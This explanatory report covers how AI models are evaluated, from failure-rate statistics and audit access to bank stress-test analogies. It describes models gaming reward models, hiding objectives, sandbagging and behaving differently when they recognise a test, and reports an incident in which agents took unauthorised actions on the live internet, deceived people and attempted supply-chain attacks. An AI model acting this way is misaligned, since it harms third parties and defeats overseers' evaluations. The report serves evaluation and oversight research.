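| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 347 days | 100 |

Testers can run many trials at once, so 30,000 is manageable, but 30 million is too many, at least if people have to judge the answers. How low the failure rate needs to be depends on how much harm each failure does.

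Large tests usually rely on another AI model to grade the outputs, and that model makes mistakes. If the grader detects only 60 per cent of failures, 300 trials with nothing flagged support an upper bound of 1.7 per cent on the failure rate instead of 1 per cent. If it also flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a run of 30,000 trials will produce about 30 false alarms, and someone has to read them all before concluding that the sample contains no failures.

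### What breaks the inference

A bound on the failure rate applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Suppose a model fails only in very long conversations, which make up 2 per cent of real use, and that it fails in 5 per cent of those. The true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A tester who tries 30,000 short questions will see no failures and conclude that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Testing more short questions would make the tester more confident in that wrong conclusion.

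The trials may also depend on one another. Testers often write a few dozen scenarios and then produce variants of each by changing names and details. A model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well, so another variant adds less evidence than a new scenario would. The usual correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 30 scenarios, ten variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials provide as much evidence as about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 per cent to 5.5 per cent.

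Attackers don't draw their inputs at random. They look for the worst one, and they can keep trying. If an attack works once in 10,000 attempts, somebody who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of success. A low average failure rate among ordinary users therefore gives little reassurance about misuse. Testers can hire skilled people to attack the model, but the rule of three doesn't apply to their results, which mostly show how much effort an attack takes.

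Finally, the model may change. Strictly speaking, testing has to start over with each new version, since the developer could have changed anything from the weights to the filters. If the change is small, some of the old evidence probably still applies, but a black-box tester can't see how small it is. If testing takes a month, the model may be replaced before it ends, and the resulting bound would then be for a version no longer in use.

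### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A tester who sees no failures can still find out how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. A model's answers are partly random, so a question it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. In the paper, a question's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour.

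Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* exceeds. The researchers convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *Q*). For the riskiest questions in a large collection, these scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against ln *n*. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of *n*.

For example, suppose that one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>), and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the line stays straight, it will shrink by a third each time *n* grows tenfold. The riskiest question in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. The forecast therefore gives clear warning of a risk that a test of 1,000 questions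 would probably have missed.

Jones and colleagues tried this on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for instructions on making each one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

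Many small risks can also add up. If question *i* has elicitation probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and each of *n* questions gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>).

If each of 500,000 questions has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99 per cent, although no single question looks dangerous.

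The method has practical limits for outsiders. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which requires access to the model's token probabilities. A tester without them must ask each question many times. In a smaller trial of this kind, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers got good forecasts by asking each of 10,000 questions at least 100 times, which required at least a million answers. The researchers also assumed that the questions in deployment would resemble those in the test, and did not study attackers who adapt. The forecasts covered deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas popular models handle billions of requests a day. A hidden trigger would probably defeat the method, because questions without the trigger may not reveal how the model behaves with it.

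### Checking which model is answering

All these calculations depend on the tester and the public using the same model. The company that runs an online service may not have built the model, and it can save money by compressing the weights or substituting a smaller model without telling anybody.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, collects several answers from each, and checks whether the two sets could have come from the same source. The tester needs several answers because even an unaltered model gives different answers to the same prompt.

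One version scores the similarity of two answers, *k*, by the share of positions at which they have the same character. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the reference copy and *y* and *y*′ are answers from the service, the distance between the collections is

average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources resemble one another as much as answers from the same source do, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large the result could get by chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recalculate it each time. A result larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones is good evidence that the sources differ.

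With about ten answers per prompt, the median chance of detecting an alteration was 77 per cent. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of them, or 35 per cent, gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, chance would account for only one or two. Compression, extra training and watermarks that identify text as machine-written can all change the answers, so a difference doesn't prove cheating or even a worse model.

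In a later paper, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Will Cai and colleagues were less optimistic about detecting substitution from text alone. They found that such tests work poorly when the change is subtle or the service substitutes another model for only some requests. Token probabilities give a stronger check, but many services don't provide them. Secure hardware that certifies which program it is running would be stronger still, though the service would have to install it.

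The 2026 paper *Real Money, Fake Models* examined unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. It identified 17 of these services in 187 academic papers and tested three in detail. About 46 per cent of the tests of model identity failed. That figure is a share of tests, not of services, and unofficial resellers are presumably less reliable than the average provider. The result is still a concern for anyone who relies on those 187 papers.

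Outsiders usually have no reference copy of a frontier model. An evaluator with early access could save a few thousand of the model's answers and compare them with the public version's answers after release. The comparison might reveal a change, but the evaluator would need new safety tests to find out whether the change affected the model's safety.

### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur call it the minimum for an informative audit, which doesn't rule out wanting more access. The two groups disagree mostly about how much weight to give the weaknesses of black-box testing and whether deeper access should be routine.

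Much of the case for deeper access is that a black-box auditor has to search a very large number of possible inputs without the guidance that the weights would give. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers used open models to design some of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are closed. This shows that white-box methods are powerful, but also that an outsider can sometimes benefit from them without having the target's weights. As another partial remedy, Cen and Alur suggest choosing each new input based on the previous answers, which catches more violations with the same number of queries.

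Another objection is that an auditor can't tell from the outputs which part of the system produced them. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model itself may be well trained, or a filter may have blocked an answer the model would have given. Cen and Alur see an advantage in testing the whole system, because the auditor can use the same test for every developer and keep using it when a developer redesigns its model. Whether testing the whole system is enough depends on the threat. A customer needs to know whether the complete product works, but someone worried about theft of the weights needs to know what the model does without its filters.

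Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test can train the model to give acceptable answers on it without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur are more confident. They say human recruiters can hide their real preferences while an auditor is watching, but they think the results of a black-box AI audit are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This seems too strong, because a service can switch models after the test, and a model can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Cen and Alur acknowledge that making audits hard to manipulate is a problem for future work.

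Perhaps the most important premise is that black-box tests can't rule out failures on inputs nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues think white-box methods can help, and give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If nobody could tell from the model's internal computations whether a user had revealed conservative or liberal views, the model would be unlikely to adjust its answers to match. The argument is good in principle, but an auditor may fail to find the information because the search method is poor, and Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect. Random sampling can't rule out a failure either, but it lets the auditor calculate how common the failure could be.

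The two papers largely agree that black-box results rarely show why a model failed or how to repair it. These results also don't reveal what the developer intended, which often matters in law. Cen and Alur therefore accept that auditors will sometimes need token probabilities or information about how the developer built the system, but they don't think auditors generally need access to everything.

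To decide how much evidence is enough, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong. If the auditor presumes that the model is safe, the developer has a reason to provide as little evidence as possible, since the presumption stands without it. If the auditor presumes that the model is unsafe, the developer has to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption. Under the rule of three, overturning the presumption that a model fails at least once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the developer's terms allow only 2,000 queries, the auditor knows in advance that the audit cannot overturn it.

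New York City requires independent bias audits of hiring software. Its rules ask for enough data to be "statistically significant", but they don't specify what auditors should presume. A significant result can only overturn a presumption, so if the auditor presumes that the software is fair, and it is, collecting more data will produce a significant result only by chance. Cen and Alur add that auditors who test for many problems at once must allow for false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, a flawless system has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one.

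Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, agree with Casper and colleagues and try to make deeper access practical. They compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope, and complain that it mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. That complaint is unfair to well-designed tests, which measure a model's behavior and don't rely on its claims about itself. Their proposals on security are more useful. They would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's premises but think this is not yet feasible, so they propose remote access in which the weights stay on protected servers. Contracts would bind the evaluators to secrecy, and national authorities would accredit them. They suggest starting with the most advanced models and the riskiest uses.

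Casper and colleagues had earlier proposed similar safeguards, including a system that would let auditors run almost any analysis on the weights without being able to copy them. They also want audit reports to state what access the auditor had. This would take little effort, and readers can't interpret an audit that found no problems without knowing it.

### Experiments with different levels of access

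Researchers can test these arguments by planting a secret in a model and seeing who finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate program that scores the language model's answers. The researchers taught a language model about a list of supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws on the list that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

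Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model, did not discover it.

This result is weaker evidence for the value of deep access than it looks. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with black-box access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result also doesn't show which mattered more. The experiment does show that outsiders with deep access can find a hidden objective in a few days, though it is less certain that they could do the same with another model.

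Models may also underperform on purpose on tests of their abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built five models, two of which concealed what they could do, and asked a team of three or four people to identify them. The team first spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and studying their internal computations, but classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

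Extra access may have helped, but the team also had more time and knew the models better by then. Only one team took part, and the people who built the models were trying to fool it. Taylor and colleagues therefore decline to estimate how often such methods work.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator because auditors are in short supply. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One model favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another tried to make users emotionally attached to it. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and could make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour each time.

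| Experiment | Access | Time or effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data | 3 days | 3 of 3 teams found the objective |
| Marks and colleagues | Questions and answers only | 3 days | The only team did not find it |
| Taylor and colleagues | Outputs and internal computations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues | The same, plus further training | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |
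| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary chat | 25,000 tokens of AI work | 35.5% of runs successful |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Chat plus the three best black-box tools, one at a time | 25,000 tokens of AI work | 51.6% to 58.0% of runs successful |

The best tools used a second AI model to write many varied inputs. One of these tools had the model under investigation write the user's side of a conversation. This exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, because the users it invented kept claiming to work there. The investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model with this tool, but rarely with ordinary chat.

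White-box tools did worse. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but on models trained more strongly against confessing, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone. The tools often produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. Other tools distracted it. One meant to make models more honest led them to confess to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

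These results suggest that extra access doesn't help an auditor much if they lack the skill or time to use it, but they don't refute Casper and colleagues. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a better investigator might make more of the same internal evidence. The best-performing tools also need controls that many commercial services don't offer, such as making a model continue raw text outside the chat format, so an ordinary customer might not be able to copy them.

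The investigator in AuditBench always had something to find, but real auditors don't know whether there is anything, and they can be too suspicious. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a blind AI auditor that read models' answers and had to decide whether each model had a hidden goal. In one setup, a prompt forbade the models from denying that they had goals. After reading 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted goal, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden goal only 8 per cent of the time. It typically reported a goal of maximising user engagement, which the model had made up. With two other prompts, the auditor was right 49 and 53 per cent of the time. Auditors should therefore report their method's false-alarm rate on clean models, because a finding of a hidden goal means little without it.

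### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may change its behavior, as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera, so the results can be a poor guide to how it behaves otherwise. This can happen even if nobody trained the model to cheat.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding work, and asked each model which was which. Their main measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6).

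The newest model from each company scored highest, though Anthropic's newest was also its largest, so size may also have contributed. The scores also depend on which model wrote the conversations. Every model rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the writer's identity explained 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues only partly adjusted for this.

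Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Some models mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 20 per cent of cases early in its training and 80 per cent by the end. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to hugobowne's unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in *Evaluation Awareness*, the model's internal computations suggested that it privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. Of its individual turns, 7.6 per cent showed clear signs of awareness and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. The model mentioned it in only 1.1 per cent of turns.

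The problem persists in newer models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. For Claude Opus 4.8, however, Anthropic found that awareness seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour.

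The size of the effect matters more than the rate of awareness. In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for one. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, only the remaining trials are informative, and the rule of three becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / ((1 − *a*) × *n*).

If *a* is 29 per cent, the bound is 1.4 times as high as it would otherwise be, which is tolerable. If *a* is 80 per cent, it is five times as high. A clean result proves nothing if the model recognises every test and changes its behaviour in response, but recognition does not affect the inference if the model behaves the same anyway.

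Researchers with white-box access can look for the effect directly by suppressing the internal patterns associated with awareness of being tested. Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became modestly more willing to assist with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it, while other results hardly changed. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be one way the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. Zvi thinks it should not be very hard to find out which explanation is right.

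A black-box tester can make tests harder for a model to recognise, but can't suppress anything inside it. Li and colleagues' software works on any model that accepts queries, so a tester can use it to find the tests a model recognises most easily and replace them. The best replacements are probably real user requests, used with permission and stripped of private details. These are scarce for outside testers, although developers have millions.

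## Stress-test scenarios in banking and in AI

A sample of ordinary questions reveals little about how a model behaves in rare and difficult conditions. A stress test creates such conditions on purpose. Bank supervisors have relied on stress tests since the 2008 financial crisis, and AI evaluators now run tests that look similar.

### How a bank stress test works

The supervisor first writes a scenario, usually a severe recession. In the Federal Reserve's latest scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

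The supervisor then uses statistical models and the bank's data to estimate what the bank would lose and earn in that recession. The result is a capital ratio, which is the bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12 per cent. The supervisor might make these projections for a recession lasting about two years.

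| Item | Amount held | Projected loss rate | Effect on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $60 billion | 2% | −$1.2 billion |
| Business loans | $40 billion | 6% | −$2.4 billion |
| Credit cards | $10 billion | 16% | −$1.6 billion |
| Trading losses | | | −$0.8 billion |
| Income before losses | | | +$3.0 billion |
| Total | | | −$3.0 billion |

Leaving aside tax and any change in risk-weighted assets, the ratio falls to (12 − 3)/100, or 9 per cent. The American minimum is 4.5 per cent, so the bank passes.

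The result also affects how much capital the bank needs in normal times. In the United States a large bank must hold the minimum plus a stress capital buffer, which equals the projected fall in its ratio plus a year of planned dividends, and is never less than 2.5 percentage points. If this bank plans to pay $0.5 billion in dividends, its requirement is

4.5 + 3.0 + 0.5 = 8 per cent.

If the bank's ratio drops below 8 per cent, the Federal Reserve limits its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. This requirement depends on the losses that the supervisor's model projects. If the model put mortgage losses at 4 per cent instead of 2, the lowest projected ratio would be 7.8 per cent and the requirement would rise to 9.2 per cent, so the bank would need $1.2 billion more capital.

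### What investors learned from the results

American supervisors ran the first test of this kind in early 2009, on the 19 largest banks. They projected losses of up to $600 billion over two years and published each bank's result in May. Ten banks needed a combined $75 billion or so of extra capital.

Publishing the test's results in the middle of a crisis took some courage. Kathryn Judge, a law professor, explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that couldn't raise the money from investors. Supervisors are reluctant to publish results that might make a crisis worse unless they can contain the damage. She thinks this money was critical to the test's rigour and credibility.

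Donald Morgan's study of bond ratings found that banks are unusually opaque. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014), he, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino examined how the stress test affected banks' share prices. They compared each bank's return around the announcements with the return predicted from the overall market's movement. Investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short of capital, but not by how much. Shares fell more at banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected.

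Later tests took place in calmer times, and some researchers found that share prices hardly reacted on average. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner pointed out in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017) that an average can hide a reaction. If good news raises one bank's shares by 2 per cent and bad news lowers another's by 2 per cent, the average change is zero, even though investors learned something about both banks. The three researchers ignored the direction of price movements and found unusually large changes, along with heavy trading, around the announcements from 2009 to 2015. The effects seemed greatest for riskier banks and those with more debt. Analysts didn't appear to do less research because of the tests.

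These reactions show that the results were news to investors, but not that the results were correct. All 32 banks passed the latest test, and *Stress testing the stress tests*, a column in American Banker, compared this to a class in which everyone gets an A. The pass rate alone can't show whether all the banks are sound or the test is too easy.

### Tests that missed the danger

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee American mortgages, had their own stress test before the crisis. Their regulator published the complete model in 2001, so the companies could calculate in advance how a new line of business would affect their result. They were still passing in 2008, shortly before the government took them over. The Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into the rescue and has since received more than that in dividends.

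In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen examined why the stress test failed. The regulator had estimated the model from old data and did not update it as mortgage lending changed. Re-estimating it with newer data would have raised the projected losses considerably. The scenario's fall in house prices was also too mild, but a steeper fall alone would not have been enough, because the model would still have underestimated how many borrowers would default.

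In Europe the problem was partly political. Supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. The main Irish banks in the test passed, but in November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Investors were worried about government debt, but supervisors had assumed losses only on the government bonds that banks held for trading, not on those they planned to keep until repayment. Assuming losses on those too would have meant admitting that a European government might default. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the 2011 test comfortably and collapsed within three months.

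The 2011 test was still useful in one respect, because the European Banking Authority published thousands of figures for each bank, including its holdings of each country's debt. Analysts could use these figures to estimate the effect of losses that supervisors had been unwilling to include.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 because of a danger missing from the American scenarios. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve's 2022 scenario was a recession with very low interest rates, in which such bonds would have gained value. The bank had grown so quickly that its first test was not due until 2024, but that test would probably have missed the problem too. The test also did not measure how fast depositors might leave, and the bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

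A realistic scenario doesn't help much if nobody acts on it. *Stress Testing Governance* (Van Loo, 2022) describes how American agencies rehearsed for a deadly pandemic spreading from China the year before COVID-19, and for a hurricane striking New Orleans months before Katrina. Both scenarios closely resembled what happened, but such exercises have too often done little to improve readiness.

### Whether to reveal the test in advance

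A bank that knows exactly how the supervisor will calculate its losses can choose assets whose risks the supervisor's model underestimates, but a bank that doesn't know may turn down good business for fear of failing the test. Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analysed this trade-off in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023).

Suppose a bank can earn $10 million from a new type of loan, but failing the test because of these loans would cost it $50 million. If the model is secret, the bank will lend only if it thinks the chance of failing is below 10/50, or 20 per cent. At a 30 per cent chance it won't lend, although the supervisor would have accepted the loans seven times out of ten. If the supervisor reveals the model, the bank makes the loans in those seven cases. But these include any cases in which the model leaves out a danger that the bank can see.

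The supervisor could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier, until the chance of failing drops below 20 per cent. The bank would then lend, but the test would also let through more bad loans. Leitner and Williams find that this can prevent excessive caution, but revealing some information may still be better, for instance if a shortage of capital wouldn't do much harm.

There is some evidence that stress tests make banks cautious. *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés et al., 2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests reduced their lending to small businesses, especially in riskier markets. Smaller banks seem to have filled the gap. The study doesn't show how much of the caution came from the tests' secrecy, since a bank would also avoid risky loans if a published test penalised them.

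The Federal Reserve used to publish its scenarios and a general description of its models, but not enough detail for a bank to reproduce its result. According to Hintze (2026), a 2024 lawsuit over the opaque models and their volatile results spurred it to change. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) invited the public to comment on the models themselves. In February 2026 the Board decided to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that reflect the comments.

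The Federal Reserve Board adopted the final stress-test rules on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The Board will now ask for comments each year on the scenarios and on any major changes to the models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Board will also average each bank's two most recent results from 2028. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total.

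Michael Barr, the governor who voted against, had set out ten objections to the original proposal. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the models understate and take out temporary hedges that improve their results only on the day of the test. He also feared a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own risk models and all buy the same assets that the official model rates as low-risk. He estimated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have left capital ratios about one percentage point higher in the 2024 or 2025 test, or about $115 billion of capital. The Board expected a change to its income model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

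Barr's point about the comments seems the most persuasive. Suppose a model has ten errors, five that make banks look too risky and five that make them look too safe. Banks will object to the first five and stay quiet about the others, so each round of comments makes the test more lenient. Academics and other outsiders could report the errors that banks ignore, which they couldn't do while the models were secret, but they have less data and much less money at stake. The case of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also supports Barr's fear that a published model will become outdated, although the new rules provide for yearly revision.

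Barr wanted to weaken banks' incentive to game the stress test. Bloomberg Government's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that he proposed separating capital requirements from test results. A bank would then gain less from a flattering result, and supervisors could try unusual scenarios without automatically changing any bank's requirement.

### Public and secret tests for AI

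AI evaluators have the same choice. Anybody can check a public test for bad questions and repeat it on another model. But the questions may end up in a model's training data, and a developer can train for the test. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, measured the effect in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote roughly a thousand new problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, although the best models of the time showed little sign of such a drop.

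Outsiders also can't tell whether the questions in a secret test are sensible, so they have to trust whoever wrote them. The questions are hard to keep secret from the developer, because an evaluator who queries a model over the internet sends every question to the developer's servers. Either the developer has to promise not to store the questions, or the test has to run somewhere the developer can't read them.

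Secret tests can make AI developers too cautious as well. A developer that fears failing an unknown test about biological weapons may train its model to refuse anything that seems related to the subject, including a student's question about how vaccines work. Evaluators can detect this by including harmless questions in the same test and counting how many the model refuses.

The consortium MLCommons compromised in AILuminate, which tests whether models give harmful answers, by writing about 12,000 practice prompts for developers and keeping a similar number hidden for the official test. Another solution is to have the developer commit to a version of the model before the questions are revealed. The developer deposits a copy of the model, or a digital fingerprint of its weights, and the evaluator publishes the questions after the test. Everyone can then examine the questions, and the developer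 can't have trained that version on them. But the developer can train the next version on them, so the evaluator needs new questions each time.

### Starting from the failure

In an ordinary stress test, analysts choose a scenario and calculate the damage, while in a reverse stress test they start with the damage and work out what could cause it. The reverse test helps when nobody knows which scenarios to worry about.

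European Central Bank (ECB) Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* describes a 2026 exercise of this kind with 110 banks. Each bank had to find a geopolitical scenario that would lower its capital ratio by at least three percentage points, for example from 15 to 12 per cent. The ECB chose this figure because past crises had typically lowered capital ratios in the affected banking systems by 2.25 to 2.5 points in a year. Banks could not assume new government help and had to explain how they would limit the damage.

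The banks' scenarios included wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East that included the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Pielichata (2026) reports in *Crisis?* that some banks focused mainly on tariffs. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to its own business, not the most likely one, so a scenario that didn't come true wasn't a failed forecast.

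A reverse test can also expose faults in a bank's own models. Some banks needed far more extreme shocks than others to lose three points of capital. These banks may be safe, or their models may hardly respond to shocks. Several banks projected a large loss of capital but almost no strain on their cash, although the two have usually occurred together in past crises.

The ECB learned most from comparing the rescue plans. About 40 per cent of banks planned to sell loans or other assets, and 22 per cent planned to raise money from shareholders. Each plan looked reasonable by itself, but dozens of banks trying to sell similar assets in the same month will get poor prices. A supervisor that tested one bank at a time could miss this.

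The exercise had mild consequences for banks. It could affect supervisors' view of how well a bank is run, and through that the capital requirements they set for it, but it did not change the separate guidance that ordinary European stress tests inform. That probably made banks more willing to describe a frightening scenario, but it also gave them less reason to work hard on it.

AI developers could do the same exercise. A regulator might ask each developer to assume that one of its agents broke into a hospital's computers and went unnoticed for a week, then explain what must have gone wrong. One developer might describe a test environment accidentally connected to the internet, while another might describe a customer who had switched off the monitoring. The regulator could then check whether those conditions already exist, and whether every developer's emergency plan relies on the same cloud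 provider or the same few outside experts. Developers wouldn't need to reveal their model weights, but they might leave out the most embarrassing scenarios.

### Staging adverse scenarios for AI models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has run several trials that resemble stress tests. It learned the most from one that went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how it set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks in July 2026, in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the models live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

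In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceived people in the attempt. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine runs out of 43, or 21 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 11 to 35 per cent if the runs were independent. They weren't entirely independent, because one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. Some runs also had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond it. The faulty instructions don't fully explain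 the behaviour, since agents with correct instructions also went out of bounds.

The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. He has a point about the attacks, since AISI had asked the models to hack something and had removed the barriers. But AISI had not asked them to deceive anyone, and says it had not anticipated the extent or severity of what they did.

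In a later trial, again with the classifiers off, AISI placed models in a simulated internet where they could do no real damage. It counted how often they completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, but doesn't give the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, the first two rates would correspond to 14 and 3 completed attacks, with intervals of about 18 to 43 per cent and 2 to 17 per cent. Other totals are possible.

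AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside that scope. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

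The third trial measured ability. AISI told models to take over part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weaknesses. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models had no internet access, and that a setup error gave them more access to the network at the start than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the developers' safeguards were also off and that no security team was defending the network.

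| Trial | Model | Runs | Runs in which it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action on the live internet | Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| | Five other models | 44 | 0 |
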